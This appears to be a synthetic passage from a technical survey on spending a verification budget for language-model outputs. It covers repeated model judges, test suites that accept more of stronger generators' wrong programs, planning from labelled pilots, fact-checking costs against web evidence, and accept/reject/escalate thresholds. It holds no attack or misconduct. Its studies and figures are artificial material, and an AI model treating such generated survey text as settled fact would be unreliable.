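On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges could not help. A single judge call accepted about half of all wrong answers, and nine calls accepted slightly more. On GPQA, the judges were less consistent in accepting wrong answers, and extra calls helped when there were many attempts to choose from. With only four attempts, using nine times as many judge calls gained 1.2 points.

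Kwok and colleagues found a similar limit when they averaged scores instead of counting verdicts. Averaging sixteen scorings by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its accuracy at picking the better of two attempts from 74.7% to 77.5%, and most of the improvement came from the early repeats. An organisation should improve each scoring before paying for repeats. A single scoring that used the model's probabilities for every point on the scale did as well as sixteen ordinary ones. Splitting the question into three criteria (whether the work met the specification, whether the output was right and whether the logs showed errors) gave an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion alone.

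The selection method that works best can differ between tasks. On MATH-500, the answer with the highest combined score from a large set of verifiers was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the answer selected by the judges. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for the answer selected by a single judge call.

### When the generator changes

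A verifier's error rates depend on which model generated the outputs, so they can change when the generator is replaced. Iyengar took programs by 17 models that had passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and checked them against a more thorough set of tests. The original tests had accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs but 31% of GPT-4o's. The models' ranking by false acceptance rate almost exactly matched their ranking by ability. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of programming tasks.

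A stronger generator may still be the safer choice, since it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a weak model gets 90 of 100 programs wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong, and the tests pass all the right ones. At these false acceptance rates, about 1.4 wrong programs pass alongside the weak model's 10 right ones, and 3.1 alongside the strong model's 90. The selective error rate is then 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. Someone who assumed the tests would also catch 98.5% of the strong model's errors would expect only 0.2%.

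A verifier may accept more of one generator's wrong answers than another's. If the verifier returns a score, an organisation can correct for this by setting a separate threshold for each generator. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted more of Llama-3.1-70B's wrong answers than of Llama-3.1-8B's. When Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still accepted more of the 70B model's wrong answers. Tests that only pass or fail have no threshold to adjust, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

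### When one attempt is all there is

A verifier with mediocre error rates may still be useful for choosing among many attempts, but it can lower the success rate when there is only one. Iyengar used records of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent's work on 492 SWE-Bench Verified bugs, where a language model had estimated the probability that each fix was right. A single fix was right 32.5% of the time. When the system submitted it only if the estimate was at least 0.5, the success rate fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected almost a quarter of the right fixes and there was no second attempt.

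This result counts a rejected fix as a failure, just like a wrong one. That is fair for a benchmark, but a company that passes rejected fixes to a programmer loses some of the programmer's time and avoids the damage from any wrong fixes the verifier caught. To weigh these effects, the company needs to know what share of wrong fixes the verifier accepted and what share of right fixes it rejected.

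### Planning from a labelled pilot

The best number of attempts, the best generator and the best use of the verifier depend on one another, so Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses them together. It starts with a pilot in which the generators make typically 32 attempts at each task in a set. Each attempt has a label showing whether it is right and a verdict from the verifier. SPLIT uses this data to estimate how difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often repeated verdicts make the same mistake. It then puts these estimates into the success formula, predicts the result of every plan the budget allows, and picks the best.

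Iyengar calibrated the planner on half the tasks in each data set and tested it on the rest. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best plan in hindsight, averaged over a range of budgets.

| Method | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, simulated verifier | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
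| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always use the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Always one judge call | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

On the SWE-Bench bugs, the planner fell 0.33 points short of the best plan, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short. The planner used no verifier when there was only one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more. It came within about 0.8 points of the best plan in every setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

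The 12-point losses on MATH overstate the benefit of planning. At the smallest budgets, one attempt by Llama-3-70B exceeded the whole allowance for a question, so the two rules that required it produced no answers. A sensible manager would have switched to the smaller model. Elsewhere, the best fixed rule was often within a point of the planner and occasionally ahead of it. The planner is useful because it identifies which rule suits the task.

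The planner also needs an accurate description of the verifier. A simpler version, which assumed that the verifier accepted correct fixes at the same rate on every bug, fell 2.36 points short on SWE-Bench, hardly better than the fixed threshold. Letting the planner choose automatically between the two versions reduced the shortfall to 0.56 points. The pilot must also resemble the later work. When Iyengar used old coding agents to predict the combined success of newer ones, small pilots gave estimates that were far too low.

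Labelling is easy for questions with a known answer, because a program can mark all 32 attempts against one key. If a person must spend three minutes reading each attempt, a pilot of 50 tasks costs more than $1,700 in wages. In that case, an organisation would do better with fewer attempts per task, or with a plan it can use for a long time.

#### Sharing the budget between tasks

Giving each task the same allowance wastes whatever the easy tasks don't need. Iyengar simulated a system that stopped working on a task as soon as the verifier accepted an attempt. When each task kept its own allowance, the system spent 5–25% less than the original plan, with about the same success rate. When the system pooled the savings for unsolved tasks and chose each next attempt by its chance of success per unit of cost, the success rate rose by an average of 0.56 percentage points at the same total budget.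 This matched the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

The improvement came mostly from stopping early and giving the unused attempts to other tasks, and much less from switching generators midway. Most of the programming-contest problems in the test were never solved by any generator, so extra attempts could help little. The method might help more on workloads with more tasks of medium difficulty. It also relies completely on the verifier, because one false acceptance ends all work on a task.

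### How often to check within a solution

A verifier can also score a solution while the model is still writing it, so that the system can abandon bad starts early. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied how often to do this in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. Their system keeps several partial solutions, scores them with a one-pass verifier, drops the weaker ones and continues the rest. Most such systems score after every step, usually marked by a blank line. But more than half the time, the score had moved by less than 1% of its range two steps later, so many of these checks added little new information.

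The best interval between verifier checks depended on the generator. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest tested, did best when the verifier scored every third step. It solved about 88% of MATH-500 problems this way, while checking every step took about four times the compute and solved 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special math training, did best when the verifier scored every step. Harder problems generally needed more frequent checks. With enough compute, a large verifier used every second step beat a small one used at every step.

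Chen and colleagues then used 250 separate problems to choose the interval for each level of difficulty. The table compares these intervals with checking every step and with scoring only finished solutions. Compute is in the paper's own units.

| Solutions per problem | Interval by difficulty | Every step | Finished solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90.1% (6,145) | 87.0% (12,010) | 87.6% (11,952) |
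| 128 | 90.1% (12,290) | 89.3% (24,021) | 87.4% (23,904) |
| 256 | 90.4% (28,189) | 88.8% (48,042) | 87.2% (47,808) |

The adjusted interval gave better accuracy with 41–49% less compute. Most of the saving came from generating fewer alternative continuations, as the verifier itself used little compute. MATH-500 comes with difficulty labels, but an organisation would first have to estimate the difficulty of its own requests. All the generators were small and old, and Chen and colleagues did not test reasoning verifiers, which would use far more compute for each extra check.

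### Which requirement to check first

An output often has to meet several requirements, and failing any one is enough to reject it. A refund email, for example, might need the right amount, customer and policy. If the checks give definite, independent verdicts, the cheapest order starts with the check that has the lowest cost per rejection. Suppose a format check costs 0.01 cents and rejects 10% of outputs, and a Fable 5.2 verdict costs 3.2 cents and rejects 20%. Running the format check first costs an average of 2.89 cents per output, because a tenth of the outputs never reach the expensive check. The opposite order costs 3.21 cents.

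The choice is harder when verdicts are noisy and each check may need repeating. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, address the case of many answers, several requirements and one shared budget. An answer passes only when there is enough evidence that its average score on every requirement is above a set threshold. The cost of establishing this for one requirement is proportional to

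*c* / (*μ* − *ξ*)²

where *c* is the cost of one check, *μ* the answer's true average score and *ξ* the threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the cost, as with close votes in self-consistency. The cost of an answer is the sum over its requirements.

Their method estimates how much of the budget each answer will need as results come in. It works on the answer that looks likely to need the least to finish, and within that answer on the requirement furthest from having enough evidence. Checks that use little of the budget show early that an answer is unlikely to pass, so the checks that use more are saved for answers that still have a chance. Xue and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget and strict enough standards of evidence, no equally reliable method can be expected to pass more good answers.

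In a practical test, Qwen3-8B answered 100 school mathematics questions. The lightest check looked for a readable final answer, the medium one had the same model solve the question again and compared the results, and the heaviest did this five times and took the majority. At small budgets, spreading the budget evenly over all answers and checks passed almost no answers, because hardly any collected enough evidence. A method that adapted to the results but ignored how much of the budget each check used did much better, and the full method, which considered both, did best.

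However, the guarantee covers only what the checks measure. The medium and expensive checks both measure whether Qwen3-8B's outputs agree with each other, so an error the model repeats would pass both.

The method also aims to pass as many answers as possible, regardless of their value, so it puts ten meeting notes that cost 10 cents each to clear ahead of one account action that costs $2. When outputs carry unequal risk, an organisation should therefore use the method's cost estimates as one input to the allocation rule rather than rank outputs by those estimates alone.

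## Checking facts against retrieved evidence

Comparing an output with a document or web page can reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. This comparison usually uses more of the budget than drawing another sample, because a long answer contains many facts and each may need its own search.

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A model splits the answer into claims, short statements that can each be true or false. A program searches the web for each claim, and a model compares the claim with the results and labels it supported or unsupported. The program then combines the labels, usually by calculating the share of claims that are supported. If the budget doesn't cover every claim, someone must choose which ones to check.

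The share of supported claims is a poor basis for releasing an answer because it ignores how much harm each claim could do. If 22 of 23 claims have support, the score is 96%, whether the unsupported claim is the year the supplier was founded or the deadline for a refund. Requiring support for all 23 would block many correct answers. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, independently of one another, would hold back 37% of entirely correct answers of that length. At 10%, it would hold back 91%. It makes more sense to base the decision to hold back an answer on the harm each rejected claim could do.

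A majority vote among the claims is worse still, because several true claims can outvote a false one. In *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, Vinod (2026) had a language model read the verdicts on the individual claims and decide about the whole statement. On 300 biomedical statements, this method scored 66.7 on F1, while a majority vote scored 52.1. F1 is high only if a checker finds most of what it looks for and is usually right when it does.

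### What one long answer costs

Rajendhran and colleagues report that an average answer of 14 sentences contained 23 claims. To check such an answer, VeriScore, a 2024 procedure, makes 14 model calls to split it into claims, runs 23 searches, and makes 23 more calls to judge the claims, which takes about 100 seconds in total. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced the same year, can run five searches and make eight model calls for each claim, with most of the calls used to write search queries.

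The table gives the cost of these procedures for the average answer. It assumes that a search costs 1 cent and that each model call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 50. In the last row, one longer call splits the answer into claims and picks six to check.

| Procedure | Searches | Model calls | Cost with Haiku 5.5 | Cost with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five searches per claim (SAFE) | 115 | 198 | $1.17 | $3.13 |
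| One search per claim (VeriScore) | 23 | 37 | $0.23 | $0.60 |
| One search for each of six claims | 6 | 7 | $0.06 | $0.14 |

Writing the answer, at about 300 tokens, costs only 1.2 cents on Fable 5.2. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured a similar gap between writing and checking costs. An agent's fact-check of one article written by Sonnet 4.5 cost 17.9 cents, 13 times as much as writing the article. For the cheapest writing models, the ratio was over 100.

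With a small model, searches make up nearly all of the cost, so the choice of search provider can matter more than the choice of model. *VEX-Bench* assumed 2.5 cents per search, while other researchers have paid about a tenth of a cent. At the lower price, checking an answer with Haiku 5.5 and one search per claim would cost about 3 cents.

Rajendhran and colleagues saved time by searching once per sentence and training an 8-billion-parameter model to split the answer into claims and judge them all in a single call. Their system was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. It gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 18%, and left out 15%. VeriScore also makes mistakes, so not every disagreement is an error by the faster system.

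### Choosing which claims to check

Many requests, such as those for creative writing, don't need fact-checking. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a small classifier that screens requests first and lets 40–60% of them skip the check.

Within an answer, checking a few claims at random gives little assurance. If two of the 23 claims are false and a reviewer checks five at random, the chance of missing both is

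18/23 × 17/22 = 0.60

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) shows how quickly this gets worse with length. Five random checks miss both false claims 22% of the time in a 10-claim answer and 88% of the time in an 80-claim one. If half of all answers contain two false claims and the rest contain none, a 10-claim answer that passes five checks is entirely correct 82% of the time, but an 80-claim answer only 53% of the time. Keeping that figure at 80% or more takes 5 checks for the short answer and 40 for the long one. The calculation assumes that the checker never errs, so real checks would do worse. Asking the model for a shorter answer may be the easiest improvement.

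A better approach is to pick the riskiest claims. *DeepFact* (2026) used a similar method to select claims from long research reports for expert labelling. It rated each claim's importance to the report from 1 to 5, took 75% of its selection from the top two levels and none from the lowest, and favoured claims that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful. An organisation should rate importance by the harm an error would do, because a wrong deadline mentioned in passing may matter little to the text but still cost a customer money.

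#### Searching only when the model is unsure

In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model decides before each search whether it is already confident enough to give a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini, checking 559 claims cost $0.34, compared with $3.36 for SAFE. Judging by the search bills, FIRE ran about one search for every three claims, while SAFE ran five per claim. Xie and colleagues describe the two methods' performance as similar. The methods accepted similar shares of false claims on two of the three test sets, but on the third FIRE accepted 41% and SAFE 21%.

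They also tried requiring at least one search per claim, on a separate set of 631 claims. This raised the total cost from $0.63 to $1.04. Their figures imply that the requirement caught about six more false claims and wrongly rejected about 14 more true ones. They kept the version without it, but the extra searches would be worthwhile wherever accepting a false claim is more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a true one.

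In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to group claims about the same subject, search for evidence only when a group contained a claim with a low-confidence verdict, and reuse the evidence they found. The table compares the Qwen3-8B version with older procedures and with Claude Opus 4.8 without search. A false acceptance here is an unsupported claim labelled as supported. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

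| Checker | Searches per answer | False acceptance rate, automatic labels | False acceptance rate, human labels | Macro-F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% | 72.2 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 64% | 48% | 69.3 |
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 57% | 47% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55% | 50% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% | 65.0 |
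| EAVer | 3.1 | 42% | 36% | 74.1 |

SAFE made 34 times as many searches as EAVer and accepted far more unsupported claims. Most of the older procedures ran on GPT-4.1, so part of their weakness may come from the model. Even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, which is too many if a single false claim could do severe harm.

When Zheng and colleagues had EAVer search for every group, searches on the human-labelled set rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, but the false acceptance rate stayed at 36%. EAVer's confidence did not consistently match its accuracy. On the automatically labelled set, its final verdicts were right for 85% of the claims it had rated high-confidence, 67% of the medium-confidence claims and 80% of the low-confidence ones. Low-confidence claims often contained rare names, which made the right page easy to find.

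### Small checkers and large ones

Once a search has found a passage, judging whether it supports a claim can take very little compute. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced a model with 770 million parameters, trained on invented documents in which removing one sentence left a claim unsupported. On a benchmark of about 13,000 checks, it averaged 74.7% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. Running the benchmark cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

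The gap is wider when a claim requires combining several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck with OpenAI's o1, which was given nine worked examples in its prompt. On scientific claims, MiniCheck's macro-F1 was 89.8 and o1's was 93.2. On a set that included financial tables and other structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Training another small model on examples that needed several steps raised its score on the second set from 58.5 to 66.0.

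Seo and colleagues also found that 117 of their 1,749 test items had the wrong label and another 159 were ambiguous. MiniCheck ranked above o1 (when o1 was given no worked examples) before they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, but below it afterwards. A difference of a point or two between checkers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Later small checkers have also done well on narrow tasks. *FinGround* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model for financial claims achieved 96.2% of GPT-4o's performance in an eighteenth of the time per claim. General models have become cheap too. In *DEER* (2025), GPT-5-mini checked claims in research reports for $0.95 per 1,000. It was 77.0% accurate on the original claims and 88.5% accurate on deliberately altered ones. None of these studies tested a model as recent as Fable 5.2.

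A cascade can combine small and large models. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a small model settles a claim if it is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, and a larger model judges the rest. Vinod's system first uses the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck to score each fact against the document at hand. It accepts facts that score at least 0.80, rejects those at 0.25 or below, and searches the web only for those in between. On three test sets, it scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than GPT-5 Mini with search. The smallest difference was on the 300 biomedical statements and could easily be due to chance. Without web search, the system scored 4.7 points lower on those statements.

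More elaborate tools don't always justify their price. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that checking citations with a model that used lookup tools over several steps cost two to five times as much as a single call, without a proportional gain. Rule-based programs checked citations for a fraction of a cent each.

### Asking a second model about the undecided cases

Short answers can be checked against a second language model instead of a retrieved document. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that consults the second model only when the first model's own samples are inconclusive.

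The detector draws ten answers from the first model, and a small program scores how strongly each answer implies each of the others, from 0 to 1. Inconsistency is 1 minus the average score. The detector accepts the original answer if inconsistency is below a lower threshold and rejects it if inconsistency is above an upper one. If inconsistency falls between the two thresholds, the detector draws ten answers from the second model and accepts the original answer only if the two sets agree closely enough. Choosing the thresholds took 400 labelled questions.

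Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models, all of them now old, on three sets of short factual questions. Adding Llama-3-70B as the second model raised the detector's average AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain required running the second model on 72–86.5% of questions, which saved only 13.5–28% of its compute. Keeping 70% of the gain required running it on 40–49%. If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, even that adds four to five times the compute of the first stage.

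The design also fails when the first model gives the same wrong answer ten times, because inconsistency is then close to zero and the detector accepts the answer without consulting the second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that such errors stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. Consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model could catch many of them. For outputs where an error would be serious, an organisation should therefore skip the first stage and always consult the second model or check the answer against a document.

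### How checks against evidence fail

Bad splitting can cause errors in either direction. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a compound claim was left whole, the checker often accepted it on evidence for only part of it. Splitting can also remove context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John's comments that omits their source, a podcast episode about electric vehicles. Without that detail, the search can find evidence about something else. The paper proposes counting missing context as an error only if restoring it would change the verdict. *MedScore* (2025) found that splitting medical answers produced some claims that had lost a condition and others that the answers had never made.

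Splitting a claim into parts is also expensive. On the *MiniCheck* benchmark, it raised the cost of using GPT-4 from $107 to $212 but improved accuracy by only 0.3 points. Splitting may still help the search find the right page. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but could otherwise make results worse.

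**Mismatched evidence** is about the right subject but the wrong detail. Zheng and colleagues note that a search to check the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 may find pages mentioning both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. They suggest that such half-familiar facts explain why EAVer did worst on claims of medium confidence.

**Wrong or stale evidence** can lead to false acceptances. Xie and colleagues examined 135 of FIRE's failures and traced 30 to missing, incomplete or inaccurate evidence, but did not count stale pages separately. One page gave the number of mammal species in the Amazon as more than 430, when the correct number was 427. If the supplier's old return policy is still online, a checker will label the old deadline as supported and cite the page. The error won't show up in a pilot test if the people labelling the sample rely on the same page. The labellers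 should look up the current policy themselves, and the checker should record the date of every page it uses.

**True claims without a source** are wrongly rejected. For example, a public search can't confirm that a customer phoned yesterday to authorise a transfer. Many test sets also put "contradicted" and "no evidence found" in one class. VeriScore labelled 32% of the claims in one of Rajendhran and colleagues' datasets as unsupported and 41% in the other, but these figures don't show how many claims were false. An organisation should keep the two verdicts apart, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, while an unconfirmed one may only need a phone call to confirm it.

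**Omissions** can mislead the reader without causing any wrong verdict. If the supplier accepts returns within 30 days only for unopened items, the sentence "You can return items within 30 days" may pass, and so may every other claim in the answer. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate category for claims that a passage supports but that a missing condition defeats, and *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) studies accurate news previews that still mislead. To find an omission, the checker has to start from the source, list the conditions that would affect the reader's decision, and check whether the answer includes them.

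### When to search instead of sampling again

Suppose all the samples agree on the supplier's return policy, but 5% of such answers are wrong because the model learned an old version. If an error costs $50, the expected loss is $2.50 per answer. Another sample from Fable 5.2 costs 2.8 cents and prevents almost none of that loss. A check that searches, reads a full page and gives a verdict costs about 4 cents, and if it catches 60% of the errors, it prevents $1.50 of the loss. Sending a tenth of the correct answers to a $1.08 human review would add only about 10 cents per answer.

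The advantage disappears if the page is as old as the information the model learned, or if no page contains the answer. For example, a growth rate that the model must calculate from two figures may appear nowhere online. A search can confirm the two figures, but if the samples differ in the arithmetic, another sample or a calculator is a better use of the verification budget.

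## Deciding when to accept, reject or escalate

Votes, verifiers and searches all produce a score or a verdict, and the organisation must then decide whether to release the output, hold it back, or send it to a check that uses more of the budget. The simplest way to decide is selective prediction, which uses a single confidence threshold.

### Reading a threshold off a curve

Suppose a check gives ten outputs the confidence scores below, and a reviewer marks each output as right or wrong. Each row shows what happens if the organisation releases that output and all those above it.

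| Confidence | Output | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | Right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.62 | Wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 0.55 | Right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

The last two columns of each row give one point on a curve. If the organisation tolerates a selective error rate of 15%, the best threshold is 0.74, which releases seven outputs, one of them wrong. A threshold of 0.88 would release fewer outputs at a higher error rate, with one wrong out of five.

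The idea is much older than language models. Chow studied it in 1957 and 1970 for software that read scanned business documents, according to *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025). Chow's rule rejects an input when the probability of the most likely answer is too low, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the best such rule. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls the relation between errors and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off. The example picks the highest coverage that keeps selective error under a target, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the bounded-improvement model.

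Changing the score can greatly change the curve. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With average token probability as the score, keeping selective error to 10% meant releasing only 0.9% of the answers. With the model's judgement of its own answers as the score, it meant releasing 46.3%. Self-judgement had a smaller advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, its error was 39.5%, against 44.4% for average token probability. Summing the logarithms of the token probabilities did better than either, at 37.5%. An organisation should therefore draw the curve for each score it could use, on its own outputs, before it picks a threshold.

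### Two thresholds from three costs

A single threshold doesn't settle what happens to the outputs below it. Some are so likely to be wrong that a $10 review would be wasted on them, while others deserve one. Where the boundaries lie depends on three costs. Let *c* be the cost of a strong check, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output and *R* the loss from rejecting a right one. If the confidence *w* is calibrated and the strong check never errs, the expected cost of each action is

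accept: (1 − *w*)*L*

reject: *wR*

escalate: *c*

Accepting costs less than escalating when (1 − *w*)*L* is less than *c*, that is, when *w* is above 1 − *c*/*L*. Rejecting costs less than escalating when *w* is below *c*/*R*. Between these two thresholds, the organisation should escalate. The table applies these rules to a $10 check and a $50 loss from rejecting a right output.

| Loss from accepting a wrong output | Reject | Escalate | Accept |
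|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.998 | Above 0.998 |
| $500 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.98 | Above 0.98 |
| $50 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| $20 | Below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.50 | Above 0.50 |
| $2 | Below 0.04 | Never | Above 0.04 |

The confidence an output needs to skip review depends on its harm tier. At a confidence of 0.95, an account action that could lose $500 has an expected loss of $25 and goes to a reviewer, while a policy answer that could lose $20 has an expected loss of $1 and goes out without review.

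Escalation never pays when the upper threshold is no higher than the lower one, which happens when *c* is at least *LR*/(*L* + *R*). With *R* at $50, that rules out a $10 check for any output whose error would cost $12.50 or less. The organisation should then accept the output if *w* is above *L*/(*L* + *R*) and reject it otherwise. A low *R* also rules out escalation, because a $10 check costs more than replacing a rejected output for a few cents.

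When the budget is tight, *c* should be the price of the check multiplied by the shadow price. At a shadow price of $3, a $10 review counts as $30, which narrows the band for a $500 loss from 0.20–0.98 to 0.60–0.94.

A strong check that misses some errors moves the lower threshold much more than the upper one. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of wrong outputs and never rejects a right one. With *L* at $500, the upper threshold moves only from 0.98 to 0.978, but the lower one rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Rejecting an output with a confidence of 0.5 costs $25 on average. Reviewing it costs $10 and leaves a 5% chance of a $500 loss, for an expected total of $35. If an output is probably wrong and could do a lot of harm, rejecting it is often better than sending it to a reviewer who might approve it.

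How much the rule saves depends on the scores. Suppose an error in any of the ten outputs above would cost $500, and the scores are calibrated. Reviewing all ten costs $100, and the two-threshold rule has an expected cost of $95, because only one output scores above 0.98. If an error would cost only $20, the expected cost is $43.40 for releasing all ten and $41.40 for using the rule. For a $500 set and a $20 set together, reviewing everything costs $200. Reviewing only the $500 set reduces the expected total to $143.40, and using the confidence scores too reduces it to $136.40. Most of the saving comes from knowing how much an error would cost. The scores would contribute more if more of them were close to 0 or 1.

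All of these thresholds assume calibrated confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) also arrives at one threshold per class for deciding when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. An organisation that doubts its calibration can search for the threshold directly instead of using the formula. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) assigns a penalty to each missed error and each human review, then picks the threshold with the lowest total penalty on held-out labelled cases.

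### Thresholds that adjust as results come in

Kiyani and colleagues prove that when a score is calibrated, no other way of using it to choose among accepting, rejecting and escalating has a lower expected loss than the two-threshold rule. But calibration can drift as users and models change, so they also designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't require calibrated scores or a fixed kind of traffic. The operator sets targets for the false acceptance and false rejection rates, and the algorithm adjusts the thresholds to meet them.

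The weak check gives each output a score. The system accepts the output if the score is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and escalates it to the strong check if the score is in between. It also sends the strong check a small random share of the outputs that score outside that range.

When the strong check finds a wrong output that scored above the upper threshold, the threshold rises, because the system would normally have accepted the error. If the wrong output scored below the threshold, the threshold falls a little. With a target of 15% and a step size of 0.01, a wrong output in the band lowers the threshold by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. A wrong output above the threshold would raise it by 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 if the system checked every output there. If it checks only one in ten, it multiplies the rise by ten, to 0.085, to account for the nine wrong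 outputs it probably missed. The rises and falls balance when 15% of wrong outputs score above the threshold. Right outputs move the lower threshold by the same rule, with the directions reversed.

Without the random checks, the upper threshold could fall far too low and stay there. The system would accept nearly everything without checking it, so it would not detect the errors that would lead it to raise the threshold.

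Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the false acceptance rate exceeds its target by no more than

(1 + 2*η*/*q*)/(*ηN*) + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/*δ*)/(3*Nq*)

where *N* is the number of wrong outputs so far, *η* the step size and *q* the smallest share of outputs that the system checks at random. This margin is large on short runs. With a step size of 0.05, one output in ten checked at random and 90% certainty, a 15% target guarantees only that the rate stays below 47% after 1,000 wrong outputs. After 100,000, the limit is 18%. Checking more outputs at random shrinks the margin but uses more of the budget.

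In experiments, the error rates came much closer to their targets than the formula requires. GPT-4o-mini filled in small Sudoku grids one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat provided the weak check by scoring each digit, and a program provided the strong check by comparing the digit with the solution. The table shows how many puzzles the system solved, and the percentages in its first column are the targets for both error rates.

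| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Targets of 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks than full checking and solved almost as many puzzles. Extra strong checks helped less once the targets were strict. Tightening the targets from 10% to 5% took 0.82 more checks per puzzle and raised the share of puzzles solved by 3.1 percentage points. Tightening them again to 1% took about as many extra checks but raised the share by one point. At 0.1%, the system used even more checks (3.31) but solved no more puzzles.

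The saving was much smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, where the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while full checking reached 63.5% with 2.8. DeepSeek-Chat's scores separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly on these problems. Right answers averaged 0.64 and wrong ones 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems, so more answers fell in the band. In both experiments, the strong check compared each answer with the correct one. An organisation that needs to check outputs won't already have the correct answers, so its strong check will cost more and make mistakes.

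The method can fail in practice when the weak check is very poor. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, ran it with two small models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, as weak checks on four sets of 200 to 600 problems. The target false acceptance rate was 20%, but the actual rates ranged from 26% to 84%. These results don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because its margin is very wide on runs that short. On MATH, the two models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83.

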